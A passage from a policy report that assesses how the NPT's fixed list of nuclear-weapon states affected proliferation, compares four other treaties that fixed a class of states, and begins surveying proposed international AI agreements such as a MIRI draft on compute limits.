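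North Korea is classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state whether or not its withdrawal from the treaty was valid. If the withdrawal was valid, North Korea is outside the treaty, like India. If not, it is in breach of Article II. The pressure on it may be weakening, though. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the last draft at the 2026 conference dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme, apparently because Russia objected.

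### Did the exception repair the line or weaken it?

Supporters of the waiver can argue that it fixed a weakness in the NPT. Before 2008, India's large nuclear industry operated mostly outside inspection. The treaty could not change that, because India would not give up its weapons and the parties would not admit it with them. The waiver brought India's civilian plants under safeguards and tied its exports to the NSG's rules, without adding India to the list of five.

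The main objection to the exemption is that India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its arsenal. That access was one benefit of keeping to the rules, as South Africa and Ukraine had done. South Africa dismantled its bombs, Ukraine gave up the warheads on its soil, and both accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Several NSG members worried at the time that the exemption would blur the line between nuclear-armed states and others, according to The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*.

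The waiver weakened the line, though perhaps less than these critics feared. India waited 34 years for it, from its first explosion in 1974 to 2008. A government thinking of following India's example would have to expect decades of restricted trade, and would also need a powerful sponsor and a market worth opening. The suppliers have not granted a second waiver in the eighteen years since. The membership dispute also suggests that many of them regretted how they granted the first, or at least did not want to repeat it. When the members did not admit India in 2016, the American senator Edward Markey said the NSG had reaffirmed its support for the NPT, as The Express Tribune (2016) reported.

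The exemption for India mainly damaged the idea that one rule applies to every state on the same side of the date. The suppliers exempted India by name, and their reasons had at least as much to do with American policy towards China as with India's commitments. Pakistan could fairly complain about this, and China could point to the exemption when its own reactor sales were criticized.

If the suppliers had instead adopted a general rule, offering trade to any state outside the NPT that met certain conditions, they would have been telling future nuclear powers what to do after their first test. The exception for India avoided this problem. The suppliers could have avoided both problems with a second past date, for example by opening trade to states that had tested before 1 January 1999 and met the conditions India accepted. That rule would have treated India and Pakistan alike and excluded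 North Korea. But it would also have allowed Pakistan to qualify only a few years after the Khan affair, which would probably have been enough for the United States to reject it.

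## Did the fixed list limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive counts only five new nuclear powers since the treaty opened for signature: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, though Israel probably had its first devices a year before the treaty opened. South Africa gave up its weapons, so nine states have them today. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard, whom the Archive quotes, conclude that without the treaty the number "would have been much higher".

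They may be right, but comparing a forecast with the outcome is weak evidence for their view, because it relies on the forecasters having known what would have happened without the treaty.

### Forecasts and outcomes

How successful the treaty appears depends heavily on which forecast one uses. The forecasts below come from *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of sixty years of such predictions, and *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), a guide to declassified American documents.

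| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defense secretary, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear states by 1973 | China and probably Israel by then; India and South Africa later |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s | Eight at most by 1979 |
| US intelligence estimate, January 1966 | India likely to start a weapons programme, Israel a serious contender; Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa the likeliest to want weapons | All but Egypt built them |
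| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Eight, counting undeclared arsenals |
| CIA study, December 1975 | Ten more states with the potential and the incentives | Pakistan and South Africa built them |

Kennedy based his famous warning about the spread of nuclear weapons on McNamara's secret study, which estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. Canada could have tested within two years, but McNamara rated its motivation "very low". Of the 19 countries in the study, only France, China, Israel, Egypt and West Germany had a motivation above "low" or "unclear". Kennedy left motivation out of his public warning, so the number he gave was closer to a count of states that could build a bomb than of states that would.

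Intelligence analysts were less alarmed than Kennedy in their secret estimates, which they wrote before any draft of the treaty existed. In June 1963, three months after Kennedy spoke, they wrote that "there will not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). The Black Vault's *Cold War Nuclear Assessment Re-Released with Fewer Redactions After Five-Year Review* (2026) reports that they thought politics and security would matter more than technical ability. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the analysts repeated the judgement in October 1964, days after China's first test, and named India as the only new state likely to develop weapons.

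The 1966 estimate gives the least support to the claim that the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Its analysts took five states most seriously, and all but Egypt built weapons. By that standard, the bomb spread about as far as expected, and the treaty stopped at most one of the five. Even that is doubtful. According to Lavoy, Egypt abandoned its quest for the bomb after losing the war of June 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature, and then signed in the hope that Israel would follow. But the estimate also allowed for wider spread than actually occurred. Its analysts discussed Australia, Switzerland, Taiwan and Indonesia as possible nuclear states, and they worried about a "snowball effect" in which Egypt and Pakistan would follow Israel or India.

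The 1975 study saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation", even though the treaty had been in force for five years. Only two of the ten countries it listed went on to build weapons. This forecast was too high even with the treaty in place, so the treaty is unlikely to be the only reason earlier forecasts were too high. The large number of pessimistic forecasts also provides little independent evidence. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers viewed both the nuclear past and the nuclear future through a single "proliferation paradigm".

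Some forecasts may also have turned out wrong partly because governments acted on them. Alarm about proliferation led the Kennedy administration to pursue a ban on atmospheric tests and the plan for a joint NATO force. Counting nuclear states afterwards cannot show whether a forecast exaggerated the danger or prompted governments to reduce it.

### Comparing members with non-members

Researchers have therefore compared states inside the treaty with states outside it, but their findings differ. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reviews 13 quantitative studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

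The question is hard to answer partly because governments hide weapons programmes, which leaves researchers disagreeing about when each one began and ended. Few states have built a bomb, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusion.

A deeper problem is that states choose whether to join. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing, while one that wants them has good reason to stay out. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. The apparent effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 states want a bomb, that half of those 20 start a programme whether or not they sign, and that the other 80 never do.

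| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that want a bomb | 4, of which 2 start a programme | 16, of which 8 start a programme |
| States that do not | 76, of which none do | 4, of which none do |
| Share starting a programme | 2 of 80, or 2.5% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

In this example, non-members are sixteen times as likely as members to start a weapons programme, even though the treaty has had no effect. A researcher who could see which states wanted a bomb would compare only those states, find that half of the members and half of the non-members started a programme, and correctly conclude that the treaty had made no difference.

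Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to approximate that comparison in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2016). Treating each country in each year as a separate case, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its observable circumstances. They used this estimate and other variables to match cases inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it, then ran a regression on the matched sample. The estimated probability that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. They also found that members were significantly less likely to acquire weapons.

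This is a large effect, and CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far. But matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. That makes it hard to believe that the treaty had no restraining effect, but the size of the effect is less certain. If some states outside the treaty wanted the bomb more than their circumstances suggested, the true difference is smaller than the study's estimate of almost sixfold. CSIS doubts that any method can settle the matter, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random or rerun history without the treaty.

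Australia's case shows why the data cannot establish whether the treaty restrained a country. In 1968 officials at Australia's Atomic Energy Commission were confident that they could build a bomb "on short notice", and the prime minister opposed giving up the option for 25 years, according to the National Security Archive. Australia ratified the treaty in 1973, after a change of government. Perhaps the treaty restrained a country that might have gone nuclear, or perhaps Australians had elected leaders who did not want the option. A dataset would record Australia as a member without a weapons programme in either case.

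Sorting states by their intentions may itself be useful, though. Kaplow (2015) treats the decision to join as a sign of what a state wants, and worried neighbours can see that sign too. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow argues that members become more likely to comply as the treaty builds up a record of few violations, and that evidence of widespread cheating would make them less likely to comply. Statistical tests on members' weapons programmes support this, as does the history of Japan's deliberations about a bomb. On this account, even a country that never wanted nuclear weapons helps by joining, because each year it complies gives others less reason to keep open the option of building them.

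The treaty's record is good, with one serious problem, North Korea. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. North Korea fits that claim only on a generous reading, because it was a party for about 17 years before it announced its withdrawal, and it tested a bomb less than four years later.

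### Superpowers, allies and domestic politics

Even if members did hold back because they were members, something must have made them keep their promise, and the treaty has no enforcement procedure of its own. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to enforce it.

Coe and Vaynman's theory combines two older ones. In the "grand bargain" account, most states gave up the bomb willingly because they preferred this to a world full of nuclear powers. In the "cartel" account, the superpowers forced everyone else to go without. Coe and Vaynman think the two accounts depend on each other. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply by choice, and the willing states comply because they expect someone to stop the rest.

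As an illustration with invented numbers, if stopping one determined state takes 10 units of effort and the superpowers will put in 50 between them, they can stop five states. If 15 states are tempted to build nuclear weapons, the treaty holds only if at least ten restrain themselves. Some of those ten may change their minds if they see two of the other five build weapons anyway.

The superpowers also had to trust each other. The United States would not want to quarrel with its allies over their nuclear plans if the Soviet Union let its own allies build bombs. Coe and Vaynman argue that both superpowers became willing to accept such quarrels after France and China got the bomb and became much more difficult allies. They trace the collusion through the negotiations and test their theory on a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the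 treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

Historians have questioned this account of the superpowers' motive. Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), argues that the Soviet Union had always cared much more about West Germany than about China, and that the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other. His objection concerns why they colluded, so the article's argument about how collusion works could still hold. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald raises the harder question of what happens to a theory built for two superpowers once one of them has collapsed.

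In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue nearly the opposite of the collusion theory: Cold War rivalry made it easier for hold-outs to escape pressure, and non-proliferation grew stronger once the United States was the only superpower. The accession dates partly support them, since France, China, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Chile all joined in the 1990s. But most states had joined before the Soviet Union collapsed. Collusion may better explain why those states joined, and American dominance may better explain the later accessions.

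American security guarantees are a simpler explanation for why America's allies did not build nuclear weapons. According to Yusuf, intelligence analysts judged in 1960 that European countries would not build a bomb as long as those guarantees remained credible. They thought that West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan also preferred cooperation with Washington to programmes of their own. The analysts made these judgements eight years before the treaty, and several of the countries they described appeared on nearly every list of suspected proliferators. Cost probably did not hold these countries back, since analysts in 1963 put the price of a basic programme, making two bombs a year, at no more than $180 million, or a bit under $1 billion in 2005 dollars.

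The threat of penalties also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* lists treaties, American security commitments and penalties such as sanctions as separate barriers to the bomb, but in practice they are hard to separate. The United States can press the allies it protects to sign the treaty, and inspections under the treaty can uncover evidence that justifies sanctions. Some of the effect attributed to treaty membership in regressions may therefore come from alliances. Bell et al. (2023) add that when prevention failed, the United States tried to keep new arsenals small or hidden. They also think that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective as the balance of power shifts and domestic politics polarises.

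According to the National Security Archive's summary, Etel Solingen credits the treaty and the institutions around it with some successes but argues that domestic considerations, above all political survival, may have mattered more than international constraints. A government that depends on exports and foreign investment, for example, puts both at risk by starting a secret weapons programme. This would help explain why countries with similar treaty obligations behaved differently, and why one country could change course when its rulers changed. This explanation fits Australia's case at least as well as the treaty does.

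In 1985, American intelligence reassessed proliferation and found that developing countries had weaker incentives to build nuclear weapons than analysts once thought. Among the reasons Lavoy gives is that nuclear power had lost much of its appeal, which left fewer countries with the technology close at hand. Another is that the treaty and its related controls had become a strong force against proliferation, especially because the superpowers and other suppliers managed them together. But the intelligence community was more pessimistic than in the 1960s about whether the capability to make weapons would eventually spread.

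### Arsenals inside the privileged class

None of this research measures vertical proliferation, where the treaty's record is much worse. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for fifteen years after the treaty entered into force, reaching over 62,000 warheads in 1985. The Federation of American Scientists put the total for all nine nuclear-armed states at a little over 12,000 in early 2025, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Large reductions began only as the Cold War was ending, about two decades after the five states' legal duty to negotiate under Article VI took effect, so the change in Soviet-American relations explains them better than that duty does.

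Fear of the other side's arsenal also seems to have mattered more than the treaty while arsenals were growing. In 1957 American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. Yusuf finds that such exaggerated estimates strengthened the case for arms control but also gave the American security establishment a rationale for a much larger arsenal than deterrence required.

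New START, the last of the separate treaties limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. It had capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the lapse on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal is large enough to deal with China's buildup as well. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and use it to help protect other European states. In July China tested a missile in the Pacific, only its third test there since the 1980s.

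France and China remain nuclear-weapon states under the treaty however many weapons they build. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum suggested in 1977 that China might match the superpowers' forces by 2000. That was much too early, but Perry World House now describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers". The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a race among the three would also weaken the barriers to new nuclear states. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals arming against each other may stop sharing the burden of enforcement.

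### What the date can take credit for

No study isolates the effect of the cut-off date, and it is hard to see how one could. Fuhrmann and Lupu could compare treaty members with non-members because states joined in different years and some never joined. But every member accepted the same cut-off date, so researchers cannot compare them with countries that signed a version with a later date or none.

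If the treaty had named the same five states instead of using a cut-off date, the ban on acquiring weapons, the inspections and the superpowers' pressure would have been the same. Any restraint they produced is therefore due to the treaty as a whole, not to the date. The date did keep the exempt class from growing when more states tested weapons, but a named list would have done that too.

The fixed list may have helped a good deal by denying legal recognition to states that tested a bomb after the cut-off. If the treaty had recognised any state with a tested bomb as a nuclear-weapon state, India, Pakistan and North Korea could all have qualified. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller show, in an article that Maddux and Macdonald discuss, that American officials pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested. That pressure would have been harder to sustain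 if a test had also brought legal recognition. Still, these governments had other reasons to avoid a test, including sanctions and the reaction of their neighbours, and nobody has shown that the fixed list changed any of their decisions.

The clause could also have done harm by keeping states out of the treaty. If membership reduces the pursuit of weapons as much as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate, a rule that drives a country away gives up that restraint where it may be needed. India is the most likely example, though it would probably have stayed out anyway. Argentina and Brazil also stayed out for decades, but they joined in 1995 and 1998 even though the cut-off date had not changed.

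## Four other agreements that fixed a class of states

Four other agreements have fixed a class of states at one moment, under rules that differ from the NPT's. The naval treaty of 1922 ranked five fleets, and a 1982 resolution on seabed mining reserved areas for early investors. The climate convention of 1992 put extra duties on a list of mostly rich countries, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 lets any of 44 states block its entry into force.

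### The naval ratios of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that they could hardly afford. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building and scrap many of the ships they had. On 6 February 1922 those three powers, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It listed the 70 ships that the parties could keep and set a ceiling for each fleet that would apply as navies replaced old ships. The text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the series Foreign Relations of the United States.

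| Power | Capital ships kept | Their tonnage | Ceiling for replacements, in tons | Share of the American ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 33% |

The ceilings produce the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is known. (The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives 15:15:10, but the tonnages work out at 15:15:9.) The ratio only roughly matched existing strength. In 1922 Japan kept 60% as much tonnage as the United States but only 52% as much as Britain, so the equal ceilings for Britain and the United States were a political choice.

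A nearly finished ship could fall on either side of the line. Hughes wanted to scrap the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete. Under the compromise described by Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the Americans finished two ships that were already over 90% complete, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. Hughes had proposed ceilings of 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons. The final ceilings were 5% higher for all three countries, so the ratio did not change.

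The treaty also contains a cut-off date, 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. Aircraft carriers that existed or were under construction on that date counted as experimental, so their owners could replace them at any age. With a few exceptions, the parties could not start a new capital ship until ten years after that date. Hughes had announced his plan the same day, so governments had little warning and little to gain from starting more ships during the talks.

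Japan accepted third place partly because the United States had a far larger economy and could have outbuilt it if the naval race had continued. According to the National WWII Museum, Naval Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a limit on Japan's fleet would also make the Americans cut theirs. In return, Article XIX immediately barred the United States from building new fortifications or enlarging its naval bases on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, and Britain accepted a similar freeze in Hong Kong. These limits made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. The NPT offered non-nuclear-weapon states help with civilian nuclear technology, but it put no comparable limit on the forces of the nuclear-weapon states.

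The treaty barred cruisers over 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. So navies competed in cruisers until a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited those too. The London treaty also postponed the replacement of capital ships until after 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

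A party that disliked its ratio could ask for a conference if circumstances had changed, but amendments needed every party's agreement. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936, but any party could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. At a conference in London a year later, it asked for the same tonnage limit for each of the main navies. The others refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

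Japan's industry had not caught up with America's by then. But Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and officers who had always resented the ratio had gained control of naval policy. Katō had thought the ratio better than an arms race that Japan would lose, but his successors wanted equality and saw any lower rank as an insult.

### Thirty million dollars on the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted on 30 April 1982, treats the minerals of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining. The minerals of interest at the time were polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper that lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down. Some companies and governments had been looking for them for years and wanted assurance that the new system would protect their investments. The lack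 of such protection was one of the United States' objections in 1981, according to the International Seabed Authority's *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (2002).

The conference answered with Resolution II, which created a class of "pioneer investors". An early draft, in the United Nations' *Proposals made by the President of the Conference* (1982), named no countries and defined the class only by a dated test. Any state that signed the convention, or any company from such a state, would qualify if it had spent at least $30 million on nodules before 1 January 1983. Developing states would qualify with a smaller sum.

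Twenty days later, a revised draft combined the cut-off date test with a list of names. The United Nations' *Report of the President to the Conference* (1982) sets out three ways to qualify.

| Who could qualify | Number of places | Spending required | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, or a company from each | One each | $30 million | 1 January 1983 |
| Consortia of companies from eight named countries, including the United States, Britain and West Germany | Four | $30 million | 1 January 1983 |
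| Any developing state that signed, or a company from one | No limit stated | $30 million | 1 January 1985 |

Developing states got two extra years in place of their earlier discount. This agreement named India as a member of its class, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 line had excluded India from the nuclear-weapon states.

A pioneer investor got the exclusive right to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres. It also had priority for mining permits over every later applicant except the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. In exchange, it had to survey enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal value. The Preparatory Commission, which ran the scheme until the convention entered into force, then chose which part to reserve for the Enterprise and developing countries, so an applicant that made one part better risked losing it. Investors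 also had to give up half of their own area in stages and train people from other countries.

Most of the likely investors were companies or state enterprises, so the resolution needed a rule for crediting each one to a country. A state that had signed the convention would certify how much the company had spent. The company had to have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals had to control it. If the state later lost its standing because it failed to ratify, the company had six months to find another sponsor that had effective control over it. Drafters of an AI treaty would need a similar rule.

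The conference adopted the package eight months before one cut-off date and 32 months before the other. Under the racing model, this gave states and companies a reason to spend quickly, but there is little sign that they did so before 1983. Kotlinski (1994), in *The new order in the world's oceans and seas*, traces the French programme to about 1970, Japan's surveys to 1975 and India's to 1977, while the four consortia had all formed by 1977. Most of the investors the resolution was meant to cover were therefore already at work, and some had probably spent the $30 million before anyone proposed the figure.

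Getting the states with places in the class to accept it was harder. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. American companies had leading roles in the consortia, but the United States voted against the convention because it objected to much else in the mining rules. The Soviet Union's allies abstained because they thought the resolution gave too many sites to Western countries. The United Nations record of the debate also includes a complaint that the resolution legitimised national mining laws that the conference had declared illegal. Six industrial countries passed such laws between 1980 and 1985 and recognised one another's claims outside the convention. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign the convention, and the four places for consortia stayed empty.

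Even the states inside the scheme had to agree on who would get which piece of seabed. French and Soviet claims overlapped heavily, and overlaps among the applicants covered up to 60% of the area claimed, according to *The Preparatory Commission*, an unsigned paper from the period. The applicants settled these overlaps in 1986, and an agreement in August 1987 resolved the remaining conflicts with the consortia. The commission registered India on 17 August 1987 and France, Japan and the Soviet Union in December.

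It also moved the later cut-off date to the convention's entry into force for developing states other than India. China registered an investor in 1991 and South Korea followed in August 1994, three months before the convention entered into force. Another newcomer was Interoceanmetal, a joint organisation of the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Kotlinski records that it was founded in April 1987, more than two years after the original date for developing states, and received its certificate in 1992. The United Nations' *Statement of the Chairman of the Preparatory Commission* (1993) lists it alongside the five investors registered before it.

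The early members could easily accept these additions because each already had its own area, which a seventh investor did not reduce. They also had little immediate profit to protect. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped by the end of the 1980s, according to the International Seabed Authority, and governments were continuing research on a much smaller scale.

A new agreement on seabed mining in 1994 turned the pioneers into ordinary licence holders. They would count as qualified if they applied for an exploration contract within 36 months of the convention's entry into force (International Seabed Authority, 2010). All seven applied on 19 August 1997 (International Seabed Authority, 1998). The 1994 agreement also dropped the planned limits on seabed production, so priority for a permit was no longer worth much. The Authority has since given exploration contracts to many others,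 including companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Kotlinski expected commercial mining by 2025 or even 2020, but nobody had started by then.

### The climate convention's list of 1992

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change assigns duties to countries listed by name. Annex I names those that had to adopt policies aimed at returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels. It originally contained all 24 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, along with 11 former communist countries in Europe and the European Economic Community. A shorter list, Annex II, contained only the OECD members and the Community, and they also had to help pay for climate action in developing countries.

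Later changes in OECD membership did not automatically change either list, because the convention does not make membership the test. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither moved into Annex I. A state outside Annex I can volunteer for its duties, and the parties have added a few small European countries, such as Malta and Cyprus. An amendment to the list needs the approval of the state concerned.

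Turkey was on both lists because it had been an OECD member since 1961, although it was much poorer than most of the other countries on them. It stayed outside the convention for years while it asked the parties to remove it from the lists. In 2001 they agreed to take it off Annex II and recognised that its circumstances differed from those of other Annex I countries, and it joined the convention in 2004. Turkey wanted to leave its class because membership cost money, whereas a state with a grievance about its class under the NPT usually wants to join the five nuclear-weapon states.

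The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made the list matter far more by setting binding emission targets only for countries in Annex I. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting new commitments for developing countries over the same period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006 but still had no target under the protocol.

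China's defenders reasonably pointed out that the rich countries had produced most of the carbon dioxide emissions up to 1992, and that the average Chinese person still emitted far less than the average American. A list based on past responsibility would not have changed much just because China was growing. But the convention contained no formula for applying that principle, so the parties had no agreed way to decide when a country's position had changed enough to reclassify it.

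In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments avoided reopening the list. Every party must prepare and report on its own emission target, whether or not the 1992 convention's annexes list it. The agreement never mentions Annex I. It still says that "developed" countries should take the lead on cuts and must provide finance, but it does not define them, and governments often use the old lists when they argue about money. At the Baku climate conference in 2024, they were still arguing over whether China and the rich Gulf states should pay. The annexes remain in the convention, but countries' obligations depend on them much less than they did under Kyoto.

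### The test ban's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions by every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. The class of states appears in the rule for entry into force, Article XIV, which requires ratification by all 44 states listed in Annex 2.

The drafters chose the 44 states by criteria tied to specific dates, then listed them by name. A state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva successor to the ENDC, on 18 June 1996, and to have taken part in its session that year. It also had to appear in one of two IAEA lists of countries with nuclear reactors, published in December 1995 and April 1996. Reactors were a rough measure of nuclear capability. The conference had admitted 23 new members on 17 June, including Israel and North Korea, so setting the date at 18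 June brought both of them into the 44.

Britain, Russia and China had insisted that the treaty should not bind them unless it also bound India, Pakistan and Israel. The reactor test achieved this without singling out those three. It also gave a veto to states such as Peru, Bangladesh and Zaire, which had small research reactors and no weapons programme. India objected that the rule pressured it to accept a treaty it had already decided not to sign. India blocked agreement in Geneva, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

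The NPT needed ratification by only its three depositaries and 40 other states, and it entered into force after 20 months. The test-ban treaty is still not in force after three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but never ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing.

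The list is also out of date in smaller ways. It still uses the name "Zaire", though the country became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. The United Arab Emirates started its first power reactor in 2020 but has no veto, because it had no reactor in the IAEA's lists of the 1990s. Updating the list would not help bring the treaty into force, because the nine states whose ratifications are missing include those that the drafters most wanted to bind.

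The parties also cannot correct the rule through the treaty, because amendments are possible only after entry into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states. Governments that have ratified can hold conferences to encourage the rest, but the conferences cannot shorten the list.

The treaty has still had some effect. In the twenty years after 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's tests. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty enters into force. This limit matters more now that the United States has accused China of a secret test.

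### Comparing the four

| Agreement | Privilege or burden | Past or future date | Exit | Revision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Larger fleets for two powers, limits on all five | Past: fleets as agreed at the conference | Any party could end it for all on two years' notice | All parties had to agree | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Seabed resolution, 1982 | Privilege: exclusive exploration areas | Future: 1983, and 1985 for developing states | States could stay out, and lost their place if they did not ratify | The commission moved the later date | Seven investors became ordinary licence holders |
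| Climate convention, 1992 | Burden: emission policies and finance | A named list with no cut-off date, based on the OECD of 1992 | One year's notice, after three years as a party | A new member of the list had to consent | In force, but the Paris Agreement relies on it much less |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | A veto over entry into force | Past: records of 1995 and 1996 | A state can simply not ratify | None before entry into force | Not in force |

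The seabed scheme adapted most easily, and it was the only one in which a common body could admit newcomers without requiring each existing member to give something up. In the other three, a change needed the consent of the governments with the best reason to refuse. Britain and the United States would not grant Japan equal fleets, China would not volunteer for Annex I of the climate convention, and no state in Annex 2 of the test-ban treaty can lose its veto before that treaty enters into force. Japan responded by leaving the naval agreement. The climate negotiators kept the old list and wrote a new agreement beside it, much as the nuclear suppliers changed their trade rules for India without changing its class under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

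Who complains as power shifts seems to depend on whether membership is a privilege or a burden. Japan wanted the higher rank for itself. Under the climate convention, the United States complained because it was on the list while a rival grew outside it. Fixing a burden instead of a privilege therefore does not prevent disputes over a rising state, but it gives that state a reason to defend the agreement.

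The only clear future dates in the table did not cause an obvious rush, but nodules had proved disappointing and private companies were already losing interest in them. The case is therefore weak evidence of what states would do for a status they badly wanted. It is better evidence that negotiators find it hard to keep to a cut-off date. The commission admitted an organisation that had not existed on the original date, because excluding it would have benefited nobody.

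These four cases were chosen because they differ, and they cannot prove much. They differ in subject, period, type of class, date and exit all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Each outcome also has another explanation. Japan's politics might have destroyed even a fairer naval treaty, and low metal prices did as much as flexible rules to calm the dispute over the seabed. If the test ban had needed any 44 ratifications instead of 44 particular ones, it would probably be in force, but it still would not bind the United States or China. The NPT itself does not fit the apparent pattern, because its privileged class is just as hard to change, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

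## How proposed AI agreements and present controls sort states

No treaty yet limits which states may train frontier AI. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the first binding treaty on AI was the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers have written their own drafts and outlines of treaties, some modelled on the NPT.

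Two drafts connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contain no NPT-style cut-off date for states, and neither do the outlines of a Secure Chips Agreement and a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. These proposals borrow other parts of the nuclear system, mainly its inspections and export rules.

### A council of two

MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

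The draft sets the same training limits for every party. None may conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use six times the permitted compute. The United States would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement cedes the US technological lead.

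The rules on who runs the system create the privileged class. Article III names the United States and China as the initial members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The Council appoints the director of the technical body that does the daily work, and either member can veto that body's decisions. The two members can invite other parties to join their discussions and see sensitive information, but those parties cannot vote.

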